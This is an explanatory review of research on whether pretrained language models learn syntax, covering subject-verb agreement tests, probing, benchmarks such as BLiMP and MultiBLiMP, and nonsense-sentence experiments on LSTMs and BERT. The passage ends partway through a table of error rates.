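# What pretrained language models know about syntax, and what agreement tests and probes reveal

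## What would it mean for a language model to know syntax?

A language model is a system that predicts words from the words around them. Developers train these models on very large amounts of ordinary text, without grammar rules or labels for subjects and verbs, yet the text the models generate is almost always grammatical. Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. Since the mid-2010s, linguists and computer scientists have studied how much syntax a model learns from prediction alone. They rely mainly on two methods. Agreement tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a right and a wrong verb form, such as "are" and "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Probes are small classifiers trained to recover grammatical information from the numbers inside a model.

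Large models hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, but that alone is not enough to show that they know syntax. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that memorisation and shallow statistical patterns could in principle account for it. A model whose training text contained "the keys are" thousands of times can continue "the keys" correctly without any notion of a subject. The word "know" therefore needs a meaning that an experiment can check.

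### How a language model predicts words

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model by its output: given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. In their illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" yields a probability of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the", and very little for "of". To generate text, a program picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the step. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most common words are single tokens.)

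A masked model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a next-word model predicts the verb from "The keys to the cabinet", while a masked model also receives "on the table".

Nearly all current models of both kinds are transformers. A transformer first replaces each word with a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100, and every layer recalculates every list. A word's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state consists of 768 numbers. The numbers for "keys" are much the same in any sentence at the bottom of the stack, but higher up they depend on the context.

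Attention heads move information from one word's position to another's. For each word, a head computes a weight for every word it can draw on, then mixes information from those words in proportion to the weights. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. A next-word model predicts the verb from the hidden state of the last word before it, here "cabinet", so the plural in "keys" can affect the choice between "is" and "are" only if attention carries that information to "cabinet".

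A model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine all these calculations, start out random. During pretraining, a program compares each prediction with the word that actually occurs in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable next time. Billions or trillions of these predictions produce a pretrained model, or base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task or kind of text. Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that produces chatbots, uses examples of requests with good answers, and usually also human preferences between answers. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters as pretraining, so a grammar test on a chatbot measures the combined effect of both. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, excludes models fine-tuned for particular tasks, partly because models can lose syntactic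 information during fine-tuning.

### Two rules for one verb

The sentence about the keys comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, the study that made agreement a common test for neural networks. On the page it is a string of nine words. Linguists describe it as a tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases:

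```
Sentence
├── Subject: The keys to the cabinet
│   ├── The keys
│   └── to the cabinet
└── Predicate: are on the table
    ├── are
    └── on the table
```

"The keys to the cabinet" is a unit, and the single word "they" can replace it. "Cabinet are on" is not a unit, although its words are adjacent. Within the subject, "keys" is the head, the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies. The sentence is about keys, and "to the cabinet" only identifies which ones.

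English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so a singular subject takes a singular verb and a plural subject takes a plural one. The head noun determines the subject's number, so "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" because "keys" is plural. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun near the verb that differs in number from the head but does not affect which verb form is correct.

In many sentences, a learner could choose the correct verb form by following either of two rules. The first, "agree with the nearest noun", requires only the order of the words and a list of plurals. The second, "agree with the head of the subject", requires something equivalent to the sentence's syntax tree.

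| Beginning of the sentence | Nearest-noun rule | Subject-head rule |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets … | are | is |

When both nouns have the same number, both rules give the same verb, so only sentences with an attractor can distinguish them. Even then, a model could use other shortcuts, such as agreeing with the first noun in the sentence, which works for all four beginnings. That shortcut fails in "The farmer that the parents love swims", a type of sentence that Linzen and Baroni (2020) discuss in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*. Here "love" agrees with "parents" and "swims" with "farmer", so the first noun gives the wrong form for "love" and the nearest noun gives the wrong form for "swims". A reliable method has to pair each verb with its own subject.

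### Why agreement became the standard test

Linguists had long used subject-verb agreement to argue that sentences consist of "structures, not strings", a phrase Linzen and Baroni take from earlier work. Any amount of material can come between a subject and its verb. One of the 2016 examples begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", with ten words between "building" and "is". A program that only counts short sequences of words cannot connect the two.

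Test items are also easy to produce. A researcher takes a sentence with a present-tense verb, cuts it off just before the verb and records whether the verb was singular or plural. The researcher does not need to identify the subject, because the writer has already made the verb agree with it, apart from the occasional slip. Linzen and colleagues built about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia this way.

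The answer is a choice between two forms, which makes scoring simple. A next-word model passes an item if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet),

where the bar means "given". The test does not require the model to discuss grammar, and a base model has no training in answering such questions anyway.

Most ordinary text is an easy test, because in the vast majority of English sentences the head of the subject is also the nearest noun before the verb. Linzen and colleagues trained one network only on the nouns that preceded each verb, in order, and it chose the wrong number for the verb in just 4% to 5% of cases. A model could therefore score about 95% with no access to prepositions, verbs or any other sign of how the sentence fits together. This makes overall accuracy weak evidence of syntactic knowledge, so the informative results come from sentences with attractors.

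English also limits what the agreement test can measure. Apart from "be", English verbs mark number only in the third person of the present tense. "The key opens" contrasts with "the keys open", but "opened" serves for both. "Be" extends the test to the past, with "was" and "were". Some nouns are also hard to use in the test. "Salmon" has one form for singular and plural, and "committee" takes a singular verb in American English but may take a plural one in British English, so the correct answer can depend on the dialect. Syntax also covers more than agreement, including where "herself" or "any" can appear, and a model might do well on agreement but badly on those words.

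### People make agreement errors too

Speakers who know the agreement rule still break it. Psychologists call the typical error "attraction", and in *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) devised a way to produce it in the laboratory. Forty students at Michigan State University listened to recorded sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets", repeated each one as fast as possible, and completed the sentence. The instructions did not mention verbs. The experiment used 32 basic beginnings, each in eight versions that varied whether the head was singular or plural, whether the second noun matched it in number, and whether the phrase containing the second noun was short ("the cabinets") or long ("the ornate Victorian cabinets").

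The 1,280 responses contained 63 agreement errors, and 57 of them came after beginnings whose two nouns differed in number. Fifty of those 57 followed a singular head with a plural noun after it, as in "the key to the cabinets are", and only seven followed the reverse, as in "the keys to the cabinet is". When the nouns differed in number, 17% of the verbs that showed number were wrong.

The students made more errors after phrases like "The key to the cabinets" than after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet." This counts against the simplest explanation, that speakers mistake the nearest noun for the subject, because singular nouns would then have misled them as often as plural ones. Forgetting the head noun doesn't explain the errors well either, since singular heads led to 25 errors before short phrases and 25 before long ones. The students evidently knew the rule, but a nearby plural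 interfered with applying it.

Attraction also occurs in reading. Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, studied it in six experiments in which people read sentences word by word at their own pace. "The key to the cabinet were rusty" and "The key to the cabinets were rusty" are equally ungrammatical, yet people read the verb faster in the second, as if the plural noun partly hid the mistake. The effect appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong.

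If a model prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets", that does not show that it lacks the agreement rule, because Bock and Miller's students in Michigan, who knew the rule, sometimes made the same kind of error. The frequency of the error is better evidence. A system that followed the nearest-noun rule would make it every time an attractor was the last noun before the verb, far more often than the students did.

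Human-like errors do not prove human-like processing either. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) compared eleven base models with the readers in two of these experiments. They used surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, as a stand-in for reading time. In sentences such as "The slogan on the posters were designed", the plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 2.4 bits, making the verb roughly five times as probable. This matches the main human effect. In sentences such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the attractor stands before a relative clause, the models diverged from one another and none reproduced the full human pattern. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise the possibility that models show attraction only because their training text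 contains people's attraction errors. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) consider whether models instead rely on narrower patterns or surface cues where a general rule would be needed. An isolated error is compatible with both explanations, and with a sound rule that the model sometimes misapplies.

### Producing, encoding and using

People can succeed on one measure of grammatical knowledge and fail on another. Bock and Miller describe a 1972 study by Keeney and Wolfe where four-year-olds marked agreement correctly on 94% of the verbs they spoke. The same children performed at chance when they had to match "is singing" or "are singing" to a picture of one bird or two. For language models, three claims about knowing syntax need to be separated.

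In the weakest sense, a model knows syntax if it *produces* the right form, meaning that it gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, including in sentences with attractors. Agreement tests measure this directly, but they don't show how the model reaches its answers, and different procedures can lead to the same answers.

A further claim is that the model *encodes* syntactic information, meaning that its hidden states contain it. Researchers test this by training a probe to recover information from hidden states, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The hidden state of "keys" has to reflect which word it is, and anything that identifies the word also reveals that it is plural. A probe can therefore recover the plural from information that is really there, but the model may not use that information to choose the verb. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022),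 in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding spurious if a probe can recover it but the model does not rely on it.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information to produce the form. Testing this causal claim calls for an intervention, in which researchers remove the information from the hidden states and see whether the model starts choosing wrong verbs. Lasri and colleagues note that any information a model uses must be recoverable from its hidden states, but the model may not use everything that is recoverable.

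*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way a model might use grammatical number to choose a verb form. Suppose the verb is due after a singular subject, "man", and an intervening word, "yesterday". The hidden state of "man" carries a marker for singular. An attention head at "yesterday" gives a high weight to "man" and copies the marker to "yesterday", where it raises the scores of singular verb forms. If a model works like this, erasing the marker along this route should weaken the preference for the singular verb, whereas erasing an unused trace of number elsewhere should have no effect.

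The distinction matters in practice because the measures do not always correlate. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that, across 32 models, how well probes recovered sentence trees from hidden states did not predict how often the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Models could still use some of the syntactic information in their hidden states, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) concludes that they do. It cites several earlier studies, which often found that specific components of a model handle syntax.

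A model can also use number without using syntax. A model that follows the nearest-noun rule encodes number and uses it to choose the verb, but it takes the number from the wrong noun. To conclude that a model follows the subject-head rule, we need evidence that it uses "keys" because of the word's place in the tree, and that it would do the same if the subject were longer, the attractor closer, or the combination of words new to it.

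## How does an agreement test work, and how well do models do?

An agreement test consists of minimal pairs, such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". The two sentences differ only in the verb, so any difference in the probabilities a model assigns them comes from the verb form and how well it fits the other words. Comparing unmatched sentences would reveal little about grammar, because probability also depends on length and word frequency. A grammatical sentence full of rare words can be far less probable than a short ungrammatical one.

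### Scoring a pair

For a next-word model, the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Such products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead, which gives the log-probability score:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

The table shows how a model might score the pair about the keys, with invented numbers and natural logarithms.

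| | "… are old" | "… is old" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "The keys to the cabinet" | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| Probability of the verb, given those words | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "old", given all the words before it | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability score of the sentence | −27.42 | −27.82 |

The first five words add the same amount to both scores, so the comparison depends only on the verb and the word after it. The sentence with "are" scores higher and is 1.5 times as probable as the other, so the model passes.

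A simpler method, which Linzen and colleagues used in 2016, stops at the verb and compares the probabilities of "are" (0.12) and "is" (0.04). The two methods can disagree. If the probability of "old" after "is" were 0.02, the ungrammatical sentence would have the higher score, −27.13, although the model still preferred "are" at the verb. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues ran both methods on the same sentence pairs in *BLiMP* (2019) and found broadly similar accuracies. One model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject-verb agreement when whole sentences were scored, apparently because the words after the verb often overturned a correct preference.

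Some contrasts can only be tested on whole sentences. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, compare "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". The sentences differ in their first word, but "most" is acceptable until "ever" appears.

A model's accuracy is the share of pairs it passes. For a model M and a set D of pairs, each with a grammatical sentence s⁺ and an ungrammatical sentence s⁻,

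Acc(M, D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[P(s⁺) > P(s⁻)],

where |D| is the number of pairs, P is the probability under M, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A model that passes 940 pairs out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 94%.

Random guessing gives 50%, the chance level. A model that always preferred singular verbs would also score 50% if half the subjects were plural, but it would score 68% on the Wikipedia sentences from 2016, because 68% of their subjects are singular. A score well below 50% means that something in the sentences, such as an attractor, consistently favours the wrong form.

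Accuracy doesn't measure how much more probable the correct form is than the incorrect one. In *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, Táboas García and Wanner (2025) therefore divide the probability of the correct form by the combined probability of the correct and incorrect forms. The verbs in the invented example would score 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. A model that gave them probabilities of 0.081 and 0.079 would also pass, but its graded score would be barely above 0.5.

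### Scoring models that fill in hidden words

A masked model such as BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, so it doesn't give left-to-right probabilities that can be multiplied to score a whole sentence. One solution is to hide only the verb in a complete sentence and compare the model's scores for the two verb forms, as Goldberg (2019) did in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*.

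The words after the verb can reveal which form is correct. In "The keys ___ antiques", the plural "antiques" suggests "are" regardless of the subject. Goldberg discarded the Wikipedia items with "is" and "are" for this reason, and also discarded items whose verbs BERT's vocabulary splits into several tokens, because a hidden position can hold only one token.

To score a whole sentence, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, hide each token in turn, record the log-probability of the missing token, and add up the results:

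PLL(sentence) = Σ log P(token t | all the other tokens)

The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are old" takes seven runs of the model, one for each word. The sum of the words' log probabilities is called a pseudo-log-likelihood. It differs from the log probability of the sentence because the model uses "keys" to predict "are" and also "are" to predict "keys". As a result, the words before the verb no longer add the same amount to the scores of the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. When "keys" is hidden, "are" makes a plural noun more likely there, so agreement can affect the score at the noun as well as at the verb.

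Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found a flaw in this method. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only "so" is hidden, the other two pieces make it easy to guess, so a rare word gets far too high a score. They propose also hiding any pieces of the same word to the right of the target. On BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, this raised accuracy from 84.2% to 84.7% for the standard small version of BERT and from 85.4% to 86.7% for RoBERTa, a related model. These gains are small, but they are as large as many differences between models, so a one-point gap between two masked models means little unless the same method produced both scores.

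### From LSTMs to BERT

The first networks tested this way were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which dominated the field before transformers. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Linzen and colleagues trained small LSTMs (50 units each) on four tasks.

| Training task | Wrong verb number, all sentences |
|---|---|
| Choose singular or plural for the coming verb | 0.83% |
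| The same, with the verb supplied in its singular form | 0.80% |
| Judge whether a complete sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
| Predict the next word | 6.78% |

The first three tasks provide explicit answers about grammar during training. The network that learned to predict the next word is the only language model, and it did worst.

Attractors widened the gap between the network trained to choose singular or plural and the language models. The first network was wrong on 4.1% of sentences with one attractor between subject and verb, and on 17.6% with four. The small language model was wrong on 32.6% of a sample of sentences with one attractor, and it did worse than chance in the hardest cases. A much larger language model from Google, trained on a billion words, was still wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. With four, it did worse than always choosing the singular. Linzen and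 colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to learn agreement, and that networks needed direct training on grammar.

Later studies contradicted that conclusion. In 2019, Goldberg cited several in which LSTM language models performed almost as well as the directly trained networks.

Natural text contains few examples of the most difficult sentences, and researchers cannot control what else varies in them. Marvin and Linzen therefore generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. For sentences with two nouns, they included all four combinations of singular and plural. They tested an LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, and asked people recruited online to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. Goldberg later tested BERT on most of the same sentences. The table gives accuracies for five constructions, with the tested verb in capitals.

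| Example | LSTM, 2018 | BERT base, 2019 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author LAUGHS | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| The bankers knew the officer SMILES | 99% | 83% | 93% |
| The farmer near the parents SMILES | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents love SWIMS | 50% | 89% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents LOVE swims | 84% | 95% | 78% |

The LSTM did well when the subject stood directly before the verb and badly when another noun came between them. On sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", it was right 50% of the time, the same rate as guessing, but its accuracy depended on whether each noun was singular or plural. When both nouns were singular, it was right 83% of the time. When the main subject was plural and the other noun singular, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh", it was right only 18% of the time. The people in the study also found this combination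 the hardest of the four, but still chose correctly 77% of the time.

Some of the LSTM's weakness came from the test. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) tested a similar LSTM on Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences, which were entirely in lower case. Capitalising the first letter, which has nothing to do with agreement, raised accuracy from 65% to 84% on sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles". That gain was larger than most differences between models. Hao suggests that the capitalised "The" helped the network recognise the subject because it almost always begins a sentence.

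BERT chose the right verb in 96% to 97% of the Wikipedia sentences, whether they had one attractor or four. Goldberg had expected it to do worse than LSTMs, because a transformer has no built-in representation of word order beyond a number for each position. The comparison with LSTMs is not exact, because BERT had learned from more text and had access to the words after the verb, and Goldberg had removed some items. BERT's training text also included Wikipedia, so it may have contained some of the test sentences. The constructed sentences are less likely to have appeared there, and on those BERT roughly matched people except where the verb followed a clause like "The bankers knew".

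### BLiMP

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs by Warstadt and colleagues, covers much more of English syntax than agreement. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, called paradigms, and each paradigm isolates one contrast. Six test subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Others test negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context. "The truck has clearly tipped over" is acceptable, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. Another group tests island effects, which are limits on where a question word can move from. For example, English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?".

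A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Twenty people judged five pairs from each paradigm. Their majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues compared the models' scores with the lower figure.

The best model they tested was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

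| | Five-word model | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Island effects | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

The five-word model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from 3.1 billion tokens of news text. Its low scores suggest that counting short sequences is not enough to do well on BLiMP. GPT-2 scored within two points of people on agreement, but that average includes many easy sentences. Its accuracy was 22 points lower with an attractor between subject and verb than without one.

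A good score on one paradigm can also mislead. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is the object of "find". Replacing "what" with "that" leaves "find" without an object and makes the sentence ungrammatical. The models tended to fail on pairs like this but mostly passed when "find" had an object after it and "that" was the right word. A general preference for "that" over "what" would produce this pattern without any knowledge of the rule. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single paradigm.

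*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that the comparison remains fair because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. This answers the complaint about plausibility but not the one about variety, since a thousand sentences from one template may test a rule in little more than one setting.

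### Agreement in 101 languages

A test of English cannot show how a model handles languages with richer agreement. *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, published by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues in January 2026, tests agreement in 101 languages with more than 128,000 pairs. It covers number, person and gender agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. In French, for example, the participle in "la fille est tombée" ("the girl fell") has a feminine ending to match "fille".

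Jumelet and colleagues generated their test sentences with a program, because writing templates for so many languages would have taken an enormous amount of expert work. The program uses Universal Dependencies, a collection of real sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, and UniMorph, a database of word forms and their grammatical features. It finds a subject and its verb in an annotated sentence, then replaces the verb with a form from UniMorph that differs in number, person or gender. For example, it changes "The boy walks" to "The boy walk".

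The method only works if the altered sentence is really ungrammatical. In Turkish, "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar" and "Oğlanlar yürüyor" both mean "The boys are walking", although only the first has a plural verb. A model that preferred the second would fail the item without having made a mistake. The program therefore counts how often verbs match their subjects in the annotated text. These are the rates for number, when the subject comes before the verb:

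| | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject with a singular verb | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Plural subject with a plural verb | 98.9% | 16.1% |

Dutch clearly requires agreement with both singular and plural subjects, while Turkish requires it only with singular subjects. A statistical test checks whether each agreement rate is above or below 90%. The program drops conditions that fall clearly below, so MultiBLiMP tests number agreement in Turkish with singular subjects only. The program applies the test separately to each word order, since some languages agree differently when the verb comes first. Where there is too little text for a clear result, it keeps the pairs and labels them uncertain. At least one kind of agreement clearly passed the test in 87 of the 101 languages.

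Jumelet and colleagues scored 42 models on whole sentences. The best two, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. Both were base models, and further training as a chatbot lowered scores on average. Larger models generally did better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 86.9%, and the 70-billion version did significantly better than it in 48 languages and significantly worse in none.

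The amount of text in a language made a larger difference. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Jumelet and colleagues estimated each language's share from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The table groups the languages by that share.

| Base model | Rarest 60% of languages | Middle 30% | Most common 10% | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
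| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% |

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the best English score of the three and the worst score in every other column. A model's English score is weak evidence of what it can do in a language that is rare on the web.

However, models can score well in rare languages. Goldfish is a family of small models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language. In the 70 languages that have a Goldfish model, these averaged 93.8%, slightly ahead of Gemma 3 (93.2%) and the large Llama 3 (92.6%). Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the large models have too little text in those languages, have text of poor quality, or lose accuracy by representing so many languages at once.

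Even in the best models, attractors reduced the margin by which the grammatical sentence scored higher than the ungrammatical one, but distance between subject and verb did not. Models also tended to do worse when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one. That has more to do with how a model's vocabulary divides words than with syntax.

Táboas García and Wanner reached a different conclusion about size. They tested 25 models on more than 5,000 examples that linguists had written by hand in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Russian. Among models for a single language, neither size nor the amount of training text mattered much. A Spanish version of GPT-2 had a graded score of 0.922, slightly above the 0.917 of a Spanish RoBERTa that was trained on about fifty times as much text. But these models were all small, with at most 355 million parameters. The multilingual models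 had up to nearly 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally scored higher, as in MultiBLiMP. The two studies are compatible if size helps mainly when the difference in size is large, or when a model has to cover many languages.

### The overall picture

Individual studies use different sentences, models and scoring methods. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) brings together 3,074 results from 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Its search covered work up to the end of July 2025.

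Across many models, the median accuracy on BLiMP was above 85% for every kind of agreement. It was below 75% for most phenomena in which syntax interacts with meaning, including negative polarity items, island effects, quantifiers such as "at least", and binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. Ellipsis, the omission of words that the context supplies, was an exception with high scores, but BLiMP includes only a few special cases of it.

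These medians describe the models that researchers happened to test, many of them small or old, so they don't estimate what the best models can do. The best model in the collection matched or outperformed people in seven of the eleven categories that Graichen and colleagues compared. Models that did well in one category usually did well in the others, which suggests a general ability more than a set of separate skills. The human figures are also limited, because they come from paid volunteers who judged odd sentences quickly and disagreed with the intended answer about one time in nine.

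Outside BLiMP, the review covers results in 113 languages. Graichen and colleagues ranked the languages by how many digital resources they have, and each step up the scale went with a gain of about seven percentage points. MultiBLiMP supplied 77% of the agreement results in this part of the data, so the finding is not fully independent confirmation of MultiBLiMP.

Of the 337 articles, 91% tested English and 69% tested no other language. BERT accounts for 30% of all results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Much of what researchers have established about syntax in language models is therefore about English and one family of masked models from around 2019.

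### Which models can researchers test?

For MultiBLiMP, Jumelet and colleagues tested more recent models, from 2024 and 2025. These include Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Alibaba's Qwen3 in sizes up to 14 billion parameters, EuroLLM from the European project of that name, and Aya Expanse from the Canadian company Cohere. All are open models, which anyone can download and run.

The standard test is difficult or impossible to use on closed models because they run only on their developers' computers. The test requires the probabilities of two sentences that the researcher chose, one of them ungrammatical. If a developer returns only the text that a model generates, outsiders can see that it wrote "are", but not how probable "is" would have been.

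Researchers can instead ask a closed model which of two sentences is grammatical. This is a different task, because the model has to process the question and output a judgement. Jumelet and colleagues describe the choice between asking and comparing probabilities as unsettled. One study they cite found that comparing probabilities gives better results, while another found that asking works better for larger models.

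Táboas García and Wanner note that even among open models, many of the newest are too large for independent researchers to run a simple test on. The largest model in their own study had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

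## Do correct answers come from a grammatical rule or from word statistics?

A model could choose "bark" over "barks" after "The dogs in the neighbourhood often" without any rule of agreement. Since neighbourhoods don't bark, it would only need to have learned that "dogs" and "bark" tend to occur together. A model could also make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which usually gives the right answer, or remember short phrases. Marvin and Linzen pointed out that a program counting three-word sequences might pass "The boy smiles and laughs" in their own test, because "smiles and laughs" is probably more common than "smiles and laugh". They added a version with more words between the two verbs.

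Counting short word sequences isn't enough to do well on BLiMP, where the five-word model scored 61.2%. Warstadt and colleagues found that adding an adjective between "that" and its noun, as in "Ron saw that nice man", made the model 35 points worse at rejecting errors like "that nice men", while the neural networks became only 3 to 5 points worse.

Neural networks can learn subtler statistics than these, including which words tend to occur together even when they are far apart. Warstadt and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-2 could perform so close to human level on agreement without a representation of number that applies across words. But they said that ruling out reliance on word statistics would take other kinds of evidence, such as tests with unfamiliar words.

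### Grammatical nonsense

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it means nothing. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They collected sentences in four languages in which at least three words separated the two that had to agree. Then they replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same category and grammatical form, and kept words like "the" and "for". "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb still has to be "finds" rather than "find", but remembered combinations of words no longer help.

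The models were LSTMs, each trained on Wikipedia text in one language. The last column gives the accuracy of a five-word counting model.

| | LSTM, ordinary sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Loss in points | Five-word model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 6.6 | 52.8% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 6.9 | 43.4% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 7.3 | 56.8% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 13.9 | 61.7% |

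The LSTMs lost some accuracy but stayed well above the counting model. The English figures are the least reliable, since they come from only 41 original sentences with nine nonsense versions of each. Some of the accuracy loss in Hebrew may come from ambiguous sentences.

People also find nonsense harder. When Gulordava and colleagues tested Italian speakers on the Italian sentences, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the ordinary sentences to 88.4% on the nonsense ones, a loss of 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the LSTMs. In the Italian for "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both the speakers and the model tended to make "pedestrian" agree with "rules", because nothing in the meaning suggests that "pedestrian" describes the orchard. Since people also use meaning to work out the structure of a sentence, most of the LSTMs' loss in Italian is poor evidence that they haven't learned a grammatical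 rule.

BERT's results were less encouraging when each construction was tested separately. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, generated 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of Marvin and Linzen's constructions, such as "The gift in the origins reflects". Any noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor, meaning that it had the opposite number from the subject. Without an attractor, BERT did almost as well on nonsense as on meaningful sentences, but with one, its accuracy on nonsense generally fell close to chance.

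Lasri and colleagues replaced words in real Wikipedia sentences, one at a time, to see which ones affected BERT's performance. In a sentence built like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", replacing "mouse" with another subject made little difference. Replacing "runs" or the neighbouring verb "chase" could lower performance a lot, even though "chase" belongs to another clause and has no influence on "runs" under the subject-head rule. BERT also often did better on sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text, than on Marvin and Linzen's sentences, although both kinds made sense. Lasri and colleagues concluded that BERT relied partly on familiar sequences of words around the verb.

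This looks inconsistent with Goldberg's earlier result that BERT chose the right verb in 83% of Gulordava's English nonsense sentences, but the two sets of sentences differ. Only some of Gulordava's contain attractors, and they are longer and come from real text, so words like "the" and "for" preserve more of the original structure. Lasri and colleagues had no human scores for their nonsense sentences. Italian speakers scored six points lower on Italian nonsense than on ordinary sentences, so some loss is normal, but a fall to near chance would be surprising in people who know the rule.

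### What BERT learned about individual verbs

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) measured whether a model did better on words that appeared more often in its training data, which neither study above measured. They trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia alone, where they could count how often each word appeared.

They compared three accounts of how BERT might choose a verb form:

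- It applies a perfect rule: find the number of the subject and give the verb the same number. Word frequency should then make no difference.
- It remembers which particular nouns and verbs occur together. It should then fail on pairs it has never met.
- It applies the rule but sometimes misclassifies a word, for instance by treating the plural verb "run" as singular. It should then make errors mainly on words it knows poorly.

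The first test used subject-verb pairs in which both words appeared in the training text, but never in the same sentence. The table gives error rates on nonsense sentences that Wei and colleagues built from 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames.

| | Pair seen in training | Pair never seen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, natural sentences | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| BERT, nonsense sentences | 15.6% | 17.6% |
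| Choosing the form seen more often with that subject, nonsense sentences | 41.2% | 50.0% |

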